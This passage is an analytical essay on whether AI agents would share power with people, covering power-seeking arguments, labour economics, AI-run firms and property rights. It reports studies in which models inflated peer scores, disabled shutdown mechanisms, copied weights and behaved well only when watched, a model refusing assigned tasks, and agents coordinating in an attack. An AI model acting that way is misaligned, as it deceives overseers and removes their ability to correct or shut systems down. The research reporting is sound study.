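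Thorstad mainly criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build very capable agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use, and that some misaligned agents will seek power until humanity has none left. Thorstad replies that this argument depends on many agents wanting power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Almost any agent will be misaligned to some degree, but a slight misalignment, such as overvaluing green tea a little, is hardly dangerous.

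Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by counting possible goals. Suppose someone prefers helping an old woman across the street to robbing her. If we rearranged this person's values at random, they might prefer robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of arrangements in which they would harm her, but the person is no more dangerous than before, because the values people develop through their upbringing are not random. The values an AI system develops through training may not be random either.

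Another of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. By the same method of counting, most agents would now choose to enter, so the danger that Turner and colleagues describe would be easy to remedy. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would choose.

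Dreamland is a good objection to arguments that count states, but it doesn't affect the example of the council's veto, where the agents keep every old possibility and gain new ones, so no counting is needed. The point about training does affect that example, and Tarsney largely grants the point, since he offers no argument that real agents' goals would be close to random. The disagreement is therefore about what training does to an agent's values.

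Training can go wrong when developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In a hypothetical example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. Thorstad answers that such failures mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused to infect anyone.

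This reply is good evidence that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task, because a model can describe the right action and then take a different one.

Power-sharing could also fail with agents much less ambitious than the ones Thorstad has in mind. An agent that would never try to disempower humanity might still want to keep a cost estimate from the council if the council was likely to misread it. Thorstad admits that he sometimes bends his own scruples, though not dramatically. If agents had scruples like his, people would be fairly safe from a seizure of power but less safe from hundreds of small omissions, each made for a decent reason.

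### Caring about people and caring whether they decide

An agent with great resources would not have to care much about people to treat them well. Suppose a city's agents can produce 1,000 units of whatever they value. It costs them 10 units to keep the residents comfortable. Sharing authority with the council costs 200, because the council will spend some of the money on things the agents consider wasteful, though it will also keep people comfortable. If the agents value the residents' comfort at 30 units, their options come out as follows:

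- ignoring people: 1,000
- keeping people comfortable: 990 + 30 = 1,020
- sharing authority: 800 + 30 = 830

The agents choose to give people comfort without authority. They would prefer to share power only if they valued self-government itself at more than 190 units, over six times as much as comfort.

Growth makes this worse. If the agents' resources increase tenfold and the council keeps authority over the same share of them, keeping people comfortable may still take 10 units, but sharing authority would take 2,000. If the agents cared a little about people, people's welfare would then be even more secure, but they would have even less reason to expect a say.

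Agents who care about people would need to know what people want. Letting people decide might be the best way to find out, but surveys would provide much of the same information, and the agents could ignore the results whenever they liked. If the agents' aims were close to the council's, they would give up less by sharing authority, but sharing it would also change fewer decisions.

A better objection is that people need not have a say in everything. Letting people govern their own city might mean the agents give up 15 units, however rich the agents became, and an agent that cared only modestly about human self-government would accept that loss. People could then have a real role in a small domain, provided the agents could not take it back.

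Some agents might value human self-government for its own sake. This would undermine the argument about the veto, because these agents could achieve something they value only with the veto in place. Without it, they could still pass the budget that the council would have chosen, but the council would not have had the authority to choose it. Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could close off an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

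An agent might also be directly averse to gaining power, whatever the results. Tarsney accepts that this would make power-seeking less predictable. He adds that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. Training could make one more likely than the other. Some researchers propose training agents to increase human empowerment, a measure of how many outcomes a person can bring about. Agents that don't care about people could also respect their rights out of self-interest.

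### Written rules and the protection of other models

Developers already write down some of the values they want their models to have. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow an 80-page document it calls a constitution. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the constitution tells Claude to be "broadly safe" and "genuinely helpful", and not to help anyone do anything that would "harm others". Kahn takes "others" to mean humans. The constitution also tells Claude that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of models it no longer offers, even if the company closes.

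A text like this is evidence of what a developer wants. Researchers have to measure whether a model behaves that way, especially in situations the developer did not foresee.

One such situation arises when a model would cause another model's shutdown by doing its job faithfully. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, studied this in scenarios set at a fictional AI company, where one model had to evaluate another's performance or manage the files that contained the other's weights. Documents in the scenario described how the two had worked together before, but nobody asked the model to protect its peer.

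All eight models in the study, from American and Chinese developers, sometimes protected peer models by inflating their scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying their weights elsewhere. Kahn reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Models protected even uncooperative peers, though less often. A peer's presence also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer present and in 1% without.

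Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer should have a chance to appeal. As Kahn notes, the constitution does not explicitly tell Claude to preserve other models, although its passage on preserving weights might suggest that this matters. A council could deal with Haiku's refusal much more easily than with a falsified score, because it could argue with the agent or give the job to someone else.

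An agent that audits other agents for a council could protect them in the same way, even without any agreement between them. If the council dismisses any agent that scores below 70 and the auditor raises one agent's score from 62 to 71, the council still has the right to dismiss that agent but doesn't know that it has reason to.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested only the kinds of misbehaviour for which the original study had found statistically significant effects, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. In most scenarios, the effects were in the same direction as in the original. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The tendency therefore seems real, but the exact percentages depend a good deal on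 the details of the test.

Its cause is less clear. Earlier experiments had found models resisting their own shutdown, but Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that this behaviour almost disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of completing the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team lists other possible explanations, including role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to protect other models.

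*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* asks for more varied data and for experiments that remove or change one component at a time before researchers describe a model's failures in terms of human-like motives. This seems reasonable here, because the possible causes have different implications for people. A model that objects to any harm it is asked to cause might also protect a human employee from dismissal, while one that favours AI systems in particular would not. Song's team had not yet run the comparison with a human employee.

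### When agents treat people as the other group

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents favour their own kind. They adapted a classic social psychology experiment in which people assigned to meaningless groups still tend to favour their own group. Each of 64 agents played a student at the same school. In the all-agent condition, the researchers divided the agents at random into two equal groups. In the human-involved condition, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

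An agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of thirteen columns. Column 7, in the middle, gave both students the same number of points. When the students came from different groups, lower-numbered columns gave more to the member of the agent's own group and less to the outsider. The task had three versions, in which the outsider lost roughly two points, one point or half a point for each point the insider gained. As a baseline, agents also divided points between two members of the same group.

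In the baseline tasks, average choices stayed between columns 6.4 and 7.1. The table shows the average choices when the two students came from different groups.

| Outsider's loss per point gained | Other group are agents | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both groups were agents, the bias was large. In the one-for-one version, the insider gets 15 points and the outsider 9 in column 4, compared with 12 each in the middle column. In the version where favouritism required the least sacrifice, the insider gets 11 points and the outsider loses 10 in column 3. The bias grew as the agents made more decisions. When the agents believed that the other group was human, the bias disappeared in all three versions, and no statistically significant difference from the baseline remained.

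Wang and colleagues think the agents picked up group bias from human writing but separately learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses the bias. The norm depended on the agents believing that the other group was human. When the researchers tampered with the agents' stored information so that they doubted this, the bias returned. A filter on unverified claims about identity removed it again.

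According to the instructions, each agent's own final outcome depended on how others divided points, so an agent might have favoured insiders to be favoured in return. That could explain some of the bias between groups of agents, but it does not easily explain why the bias vanished when the outsiders were human.

The disappearance of the bias is modestly encouraging for people hoping to share power. No humans took part, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. The agents may have been fair to the human group because they had learned to be, or because they guessed that fairness was the expected answer. The task measured how agents divide points, and agents that gave people an equal share of everything could still make all the decisions.

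### Testing agents that have little power

Researchers can test agents only with the power they have now or with simulated power, which limits what researchers can conclude from good behaviour. If an agent values shared power half as much as full control and would end up with nothing after a failed takeover, it will behave just like an agent devoted to power-sharing whenever it thinks a takeover has less than a 50% chance of success. It need not be hiding anything, because cooperation is then its best option.

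Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. The shutdown experiments show that some models will work against their instructions in a plausible office setting, even when they have nothing obvious to gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied a peer's weights when the researchers ran the scenario in software that companies use to build agents. But the company was still fictional, and a model that treated the exercise as a story might act differently with real files.

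Some models in those experiments also behaved well when they thought people were watching but protected their peers when they thought nobody was. The difference between the two conditions shows how much of the good behaviour depends on supervision, which people could lose as agents gained authority.

A small change to the points experiment would bring it closer to power-sharing. The agent could either choose the column itself or let the human recipient choose, and the researchers could vary how many points the agent's own group would lose by letting the human choose. An agent that always picked a fair column but never let the human choose would be willing to share wealth but not authority. The researchers could then give the agent control over more and more of a simulated city and record whether it became less willing to give up points to let the human choose.

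## What AI agents could need from people: labour, advice and legal standing

Agents that place no value on human self-government might still share authority with people they needed. If only human electricians could keep a city's power on, the agents managing its budget would have to take the electricians' demands seriously. People could offer agents physical work, judgement, and the legal standing to own property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits. Agents might pay for all of these without giving people a say in governance, so people's influence depends on how much the agents would lose if people refused to provide them.

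### Trade when AI is better at everything

Suppose an hour of AI computing yields 1,000 bridge designs or 500 inspection reports, while an hour of human work yields 1 design or 2 reports. The AI is far better at both. But if the supply of computing is fixed, each report the AI writes means 2 fewer designs, while each report a person writes means only half a design fewer. Economists say that people have a comparative advantage in reports because they give up fewer designs to write each one.

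Both sides gain if they trade one design for one report. In an hour, a person can write 2 reports and exchange them for 2 designs, twice as many as they could have made in that time. The agents get 2 reports for 2 designs, and writing the reports themselves would take them as long as making 4 designs. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common version of this argument, in which advanced AI is to people as people are to ants. The argument is that trade could still be useful, because even a vastly stronger party has other uses for its time.

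The gain may be tiny, however. The AI can write the two reports a person writes in an hour in 1/250 of an hour, so nobody would pay the person more per hour for this work than 1/250 of the price of an hour of computing. That limit changes with the price of computing, even though the person's comparative advantage stays the same. If computing is scarce and sells for $10,000 an hour, the person can earn up to $40 an hour. If anyone can add another hour of computing for $3, the person can earn at most 1.2 cents an hour.

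Designs would also be cheap by then. At 0.3 cents each, 1.2 cents would buy 4, more than the person could make alone in an hour. But the person also needs food, which takes land and energy to produce. If the agents compete for the same land and energy to run data centres, the price of a meal may not fall at all.

### Why people might not be missed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to human work if AI can do every valuable job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work keeps increasing or its value rises without limit. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow without more of it. His possible examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics, policing and decision-making. He suggests that hospitality, crafts and the work of judges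 may be supplementary.

When work has bottlenecks, people would not always specialise in something, such as the reports, although comparative advantage seems to imply that they would. Suppose every bridge repair needs one design and one report, and people can work 1,000 hours in total. The table shows how many repairs the city can prepare as its computing grows.

| Hours of computing | Repairs with people's help | Repairs without it | Share lost if people stop |
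|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 667 | 67% |
| 200 | 68,000 | 66,667 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 6,668,000 | 6,666,667 | 0.02% |

With 2 hours of computing, the AI makes all the designs and people write all the reports. If they kept to this division with 200 hours, the city would have 200,000 designs but only 2,000 reports, so the AI writes most of the reports as well. People's work saves 4 hours of computing in every row, enough for 1,333 repairs, but the agents can do without that work more easily as their computing time grows.

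Restrepo proves a general version of this result. In his model, AI eventually works on every bottleneck, an hour of human work earns no more than the value of the computing that could replace it, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. By the figures he cites, the world's computing might one day reach 10^54 operations per second, compared with at most about 10^28 for all human brains together. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the world he models.

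This does not have to make people poor. Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before advanced AI, because a group of workers could withdraw and produce things the old way. In the proof, computing and labour are the only scarce resources. Workers who withdrew would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo answers that people own these resources too, so their combined income from work and property would still rise. That may be right, but people's living standards would then depend on others respecting their property, and much less on anyone needing their work.

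Some jobs might stay entirely human in this world, though their wages would still be lower than the cost of automating them. A city might keep human judges because replacing them with AI would not be worth the computing power. The judges would have real authority over their cases, but they could not defend it by threatening to strike, since the city could replace them if it had to.

### Bottlenecks that might last

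Restrepo's conclusions depend on his assumptions about what AI can do and how much computing there will be. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a published response to him, that machines could not replace athletes, because audiences care about human struggle and achievement. But they add that the economy could grow without limit even if AI could do only some kinds of work, as long as those were enough to sustain growth. Athletes could therefore be irreplaceable and still have little bargaining power, because a strike would stop the football season without interrupting essential services such as electricity.

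AI agents are more likely to need people for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model. If automating a physical bottleneck takes enough computing relative to the supply, people keep doing that work for a long time, or forever if the supply stops growing. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that, in many cases where computer vision can already do the work, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

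Suppose the bridge example had a bottleneck like this, with each repair also taking an hour of skilled human work on site that no machine could do. The city could then make at most 1,000 repairs, however much computing it had, and none if the workers stopped.

The scarce input need not be human labour, though. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes how scarce inputs such as minerals can hold back growth, leading to stagnation and a collapse in wages. Such shortages give bargaining power to the owners of those inputs rather than to workers.

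Human bottlenecks may also be temporary. Restrepo considers a transition in which computing is plentiful but AI learns to do new kinds of work in sudden jumps. Workers whose jobs machines cannot yet do earn large premiums until AI can do all their tasks. Electricians, for example, might be indispensable for ten years and accountants for two. A joint strike would then be hard to mount, because the accountants would have lost their bargaining power before the electricians had the most.

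### Judgement and varied advice

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the economy will still need people. Unless people check what AI agents produce, the paper argues, the economy will fill up with work that looks useful but is not. People would therefore still have to decide what the agents should aim for, verify the results and take on liability for them. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of agents that work for them. It is weaker for agents that have power of their own and do not care about human aims, because those agents may want work that is useless to people.

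Such agents could still benefit from human advice if people made different mistakes. Suppose the budget agents all misjudge the same 50 items in every 1,000 because they are copies of one model. Adding more copies would not correct those errors, but residents might catch 20 of them, even if they made more mistakes than the agents overall.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (If Anyone Builds It), accepts for the sake of argument that varied perspectives would help even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. But it argues that people would not be the best source of variety, because a superintelligence could design minds that differed more from one another than people do and used less energy. Suppose another kind of AI catches 30 of the agents' 50 mistakes, including 17 of the 20 that residents would catch.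 Residents would then catch only 3 mistakes that this AI misses, and each new kind of AI may reduce that number further.

The reply seems right about agents that can build such minds, but it is less clear that agents could build them soon. Models that learn from much the same text may share mistakes that none of them notices, and an agent designing a new mind cannot easily check for mistakes it does not know it makes. For some time, then, agents might have good reason to listen to people.

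Advice is nevertheless a poor bargaining tool, because people cannot withdraw it once they have given it. When a resident explains a mistake, the agents can store the explanation and share it with every copy. Labour gives people more leverage because an electrician who stops work leaves tomorrow's repairs undone. People who offer advice would keep leverage only if they regularly had new information, such as what has changed in their neighbourhood since last week, and the agents could not get it from sensors or surveys.

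Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human help can make results worse. They write that a person working with an AI now plays chess worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. They give no figures for either claim.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from a bargaining experiment with 243 people. Groups of three traded coloured chips, whose values the researchers had set privately for each player. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the others could accept or decline. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "advisor" suggested offers, a "coach" commented on players' draft offers, and a "delegate" made the moves itself. All three used the same Google model, which the researchers had set up to trade better than people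 do. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

Total gains rose significantly above those of groups without AI only when players had the delegate. The AI's proposals were better than people's in every version of the game, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored them, and their trades became more like those people make unaided. Even so, 44% of participants liked the advisor best, and 19% the delegate.

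This supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one narrow setting. The researchers chose a task at which the AI was better, and they told players what each chip was worth, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. A city budget is different, since residents may know things about their streets that are in no database. But the experiment does suggest why agents might avoid giving people a veto, since people can make good proposals worse by editing them. The participants' preference for the advisor suggests that people may want control even when it leaves them with less.

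### What people do when agents hire them

Agents can already hire people for work they cannot do themselves. The best-known service is RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that by July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. The jobs listed in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* include counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. The article also describes an agent that noticed beer was running low at a convention it was helping to run and paid someone to deliver more.

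The clearest picture of the work comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a study of 779 task listings, almost all from RentAHuman, collected on 31 May 2026. About half (48.5%) required work in the physical world. Many required proof, such as photographs (37.1%) or evidence of the worker's identity (30.9%), and about a fifth required work, availability or evidence on several occasions. Three quarters of the listings labelled agent or bot involved physical work, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human. However, only 72 listings were labelled agent or bot, they came from 20 displayed names, and nobody had verified the labels.

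Workers may not know who is hiring them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 RentAHuman listings from February and found that 99 had come through channels designed for software, but the platform's own data listed 300 of the 303 posters as human. People can use software channels too, so their use does not prove that an AI acted alone.

The requester writes the task, sets the price and decides what counts as proof. A worker can refuse by not applying, but this gives them little influence over the terms. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications, and half of the listings had at least 29 each. If one person objects to sending a photograph of their face, the requester can probably find someone who doesn't. The median pay was $25, and workers may get nothing for their time. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026),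 a reporter earned no money in two days on the platform.

These jobs are a clear example of instrumental use, but mostly by other people. JURIST notes that the hiring agent usually works for a company or a developer, who can presumably switch it off. RentAHuman's company profile at the startup investor Y Combinator describes a more ambitious experiment, an AI-managed laundromat. The company hopes to learn from such projects how agents hire and coordinate people, and it expects, perhaps rightly, that AI will create more human work. For power-sharing, though, the number of jobs matters less than whether the laundromat's staff could overrule the AI on anything, such as their hours or a broken machine they thought unsafe.

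### Who gets authority in a company run by AI

*How to Count AIs* gives a reason to expect that an AI manager would keep such decisions to itself. It proposes the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by people and run by AI systems. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and any action signed with that key would legally count as the company's. The manager could also give other agents limited permissions, such as inspecting a network without changing it or making purchases up to $100.

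The manager needs the company's money to achieve its goals and to pay for the computing it runs on. If it gave full control to a party with different goals, that party could spend everything on its own projects, and the law would treat the spending as the company's choice. A careful manager would therefore give broad permissions only to parties it was confident shared its goals. It could still hire others for narrow tasks and widen their permissions as it came to trust them. Companies whose managers judged this badly would tend to go bankrupt, so over time most surviving companies would restrict permissions in this way.

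The proposal is about AI subordinates, but its reasoning applies at least as well to people. An agent can be fairly sure that an exact copy of itself has the same goals, provided the agent cares about the result and not about achieving it personally. It can't be as sure of a human engineer, who may be excellent at her job and still want the company to spend its profits on something else. The manager would probably let her order parts for a bridge but not decide which bridges to build.

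Companies also give authority to outsiders they need, whether or not they trust them. A lender may refuse to provide money unless it can veto new debt, for example, and a company that needs the money may agree. People could get authority from an AI manager in the same way if they had something it needed badly enough.

### Signatures and ownership

AI agents might need people for legal standing. *How to Count AIs* cites Delaware law, which requires a corporation's directors to be human. However capable they were, agents running a Delaware corporation today would need a person on its board. This need comes entirely from human rules, so lawmakers could add to it, for instance by requiring a human signature on every large public contract.

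A person whose signature is required can refuse to sign, but if many people are eligible, the agents can ask someone else. Liability may make signers more careful. Suppose a contract has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss for which the signer is responsible. The expected loss is $10,000, so a person with $1 million in savings would be foolish to sign it unread for a $200 fee. A person with no savings might sign anyway, because a court could collect little from them. Agents that wanted no interference would look for signers without savings. The law could require signers to carry insurance, and insurers would then want the contracts checked, but another AI could do the checking.

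A-corps would reduce the need for individual signatures. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, while its AI manager made the decisions. It would still need human owners, whose names would be public. They would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud. Their authority would depend on whether they could take the key back. If they could do so at any time and find another manager, the AI would have to keep them satisfied. Otherwise, they would have little more than a claim on the profits.

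Agents need people for legal standing only while banks and courts refuse to deal with agents that lack a human owner or a human signature. If agents ran the banks and courts, they could change that rule or stop enforcing it.

### When usefulness gives bargaining power

Suppose again that the city's agents produce 1,000 units and would lose 200 of them by sharing authority. This time, 100 people's work contributes 300 of the 1,000 units after wages, or 3 units each. The people demand a share of authority and stop work if the agents refuse. The table compares what the agents would have if they refused with the 800 units they would have if they agreed.

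| Who stops work | Agents' result if they refuse | Do they gain by sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 997 | No |
| All 100, and nothing can replace them | 700 | Yes |
| All 100, but machines can replace them for 50 units | 950 | No |

Labour gives people bargaining power only if it is valuable enough, they can withhold it together, and the agents have no cheap substitute. If any of these conditions is missing, people get at most a wage. The hundreds of thousands of people on RentAHuman are very far from this position because they compete for small tasks that many others can do. Skilled repair crews in a city without capable robots would be much closer.

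Even the crews might end up with only a better wage. In the second row, the agents would rather pay an extra 150 units than share authority, because that leaves them with 850. To win authority, the crews would have to turn the money down, and each member might be tempted to take it. If they did win authority, they might keep it for themselves, since their bargaining position does not guarantee a vote to the residents whose labour the agents do not need.

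The crews' bargaining power could also be temporary. Suppose machines that can replace them will be ready in three years. Until then, the agents lose 300 units a year if they refuse to share power and 200 if they share it, so they share. In the fourth year, they would still lose 200 units by sharing, but a strike would lose them only the price of the machines. The crews would have to use those three years to get authority that the agents could not later take back.

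## Whether AI agents that coordinate would keep people within their laws

Agents that no longer needed human work might still leave people's property alone if they needed laws to deal with one another. Suppose one agent runs the city's power grid, another runs its banks and a third repairs its bridges. Each owns property and they want different things, so they need some protection against theft and broken promises. If they rely on a general law of property and contract, that law might protect the residents too. But if they can trust each other through methods that people cannot use, they may have no reason to include people.

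### How agents could bind themselves to one another

Coordination is easiest for copies of one model. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat copies that share a goal and can coordinate as a single decision-maker. Such a group would need no law among its members. Agents may also coordinate without being asked. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security test in July 2026, and that hundreds of them had joined an attack on another company.

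Agents with different goals need a way to make their promises believable. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) that agents could inspect each other's minds for plans to cheat, or redesign themselves to be easier to read. They could also supervise the construction of a new agent they all trust. For example, if one agent wants roads and another wants parks, they could build a successor that values both equally and give it control of their money.

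*Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a simple form of mutual inspection. Each player in a game submits a computer program that can read the other player's code before choosing a move. Suppose the grid agent and the repair agent have agreed to trade electricity for repairs. The first number in each cell is the grid agent's payoff.

| | Repair agent delivers | Repair agent cheats |
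|---|---|---|
| Grid agent delivers | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Grid agent cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, each agent does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, so both cheat and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each agent submits a program that delivers if the other agent's program is identical and cheats otherwise. Both deliver and get 3. If the grid agent switches to a different program, the repair agent's program detects the difference and cheats, which leaves the grid agent with at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program, so the deal holds without a court to enforce it.

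A single stray character would break this arrangement, because the two programs would no longer match. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that tolerates such differences. It delivers outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The occasional delivery without simulation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. A program that always cheats would average 1.2, getting 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, so delivering is still the better choice.

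These programs can protect outsiders or rob them. Suppose the residents own property worth 1 to the agents. If both agents ran a program that delivers to its twin and leaves this property alone, each would get 3. An agent that switched to another program could get at most 2, with 1 from the failed exchange and 1 from seizing all the property. If both agents instead ran a program that delivers to its twin and takes half of the property, each would get 3.5. Both arrangements would be stable, and the agents would prefer to rob the residents unless robbery had some other downside for them.

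### Why agents might still need courts

Tennenholtz's players can read each other's programs, but nobody can yet read a neural network this way, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that such networks are opaque even to themselves. Two copies of a model can confirm that they are identical by comparing their numbers, but an agent that receives a different model's numbers cannot tell from them whether that model would cheat. It also has to trust that the numbers it received belong to the model that is running.

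Even perfectly rational agents could fail to reach a deal. Drawing on bargaining theory, Assadi notes that an agent may have private information that it cannot reveal without weakening itself. For example, if the grid agent showed how long its fuel reserves would last, the repair agent might wait until they ran out to make its demands. An agent may also be unable to guarantee that it will keep a deal, for instance because someone might retrain it.

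A jointly built enforcer, or "treaty bot", would help only if both sides could check it. Assadi warns that one builder might hide a flaw to exploit later, and that a less skilled builder might not find it.

How well agents solve these problems matters for people, who would have trouble joining deals based on inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could neither design a trustworthy mind nor tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. People can use courts and reputations, however, because these depend on what a party has done. Agents that could verify only their own copies would also need them to deal with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect agents to find better methods eventually, because guaranteed trust would be so valuable to them. This may be right, but agents could spend years working under ordinary law first, and much of the case for keeping people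 within the law depends on what happens in those years.

### Why agents might respect human property

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. He argued that people could prosper even in a very strange world if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves.

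Assadi tries to explain why AI agents would use the same law as people. Alaska's wealth, not counting federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war, but they leave Alaska's property alone. Assadi thinks the main reason is that a seizure would make everyone else fear being next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those who kept theirs would find less to buy. If agents seized human property, each agent would fear that the others would take its property next. This fear would protect people even if they did no work and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

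Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned crops from peasants between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot explain the whole collapse. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the grain, whereas agents would be taking it from people who produced nothing. As Filan objects, the usual reasons for property rights hardly apply to such owners. The agents would suffer only if the seizure frightened other agents.

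Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, makes a related case in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*. At first, people will own the computers, the factories and the power contracts. If the law is not too burdensome, AI firms that lease these from people should grow faster than AI systems trying to build their own civilisation in the desert. Patel hopes that governments could then tax AI to support people, much as they tax workers to support pensioners. He estimates that Americans with six-figure incomes give up about 20% of their income to support pensioners. They pay because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse, though they might leave if the rate were 99%.

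Both writers conclude that AI systems should own property, since an agent that owns nothing has little to lose from disorder. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, adds a commercial argument. If AI systems could keep their wages, developers could recover their costs only by building systems that willingly paid them back, which would give developers more reason to solve alignment. Filan replies that a developer who could build such systems could probably also make them do whatever else it wanted, and people would then need the protection of property rights much less. Assadi answers that later systems might drift away from the values of the early ones.

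### How repeated trade changes the choice between peace and attack

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, use game theory to ask when people and AI systems would live in peace. They start from current law, which treats an AI system as property that its owner may delete or retrain. In their game, an attack by people means shutting AI systems down or retraining them permanently, and an attack by AI systems means permanently disempowering people. The first number in each cell is the people's payoff.

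| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000. A law against deleting AI systems might not be enough to change this. Suppose people keep exploiting the systems but treat them well enough to shift 1,500 of the 5,000 to them. The systems would get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 from fighting back, and people would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 from leaving the systems alone. But if exploiting a peaceful opponent yields only 3,999 in total, no transfer works, because the systems need more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement.

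Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. If the two sides exchange electricity for repairs under an enforceable contract, a court can make a side that cheats pay damages. In their version, cheating a partner who delivers then yields 2 instead of 5, so both sides deliver and each gets 3. A successful attack yields 5,000, far more than a single trade, but it ends trade that could otherwise continue. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001.

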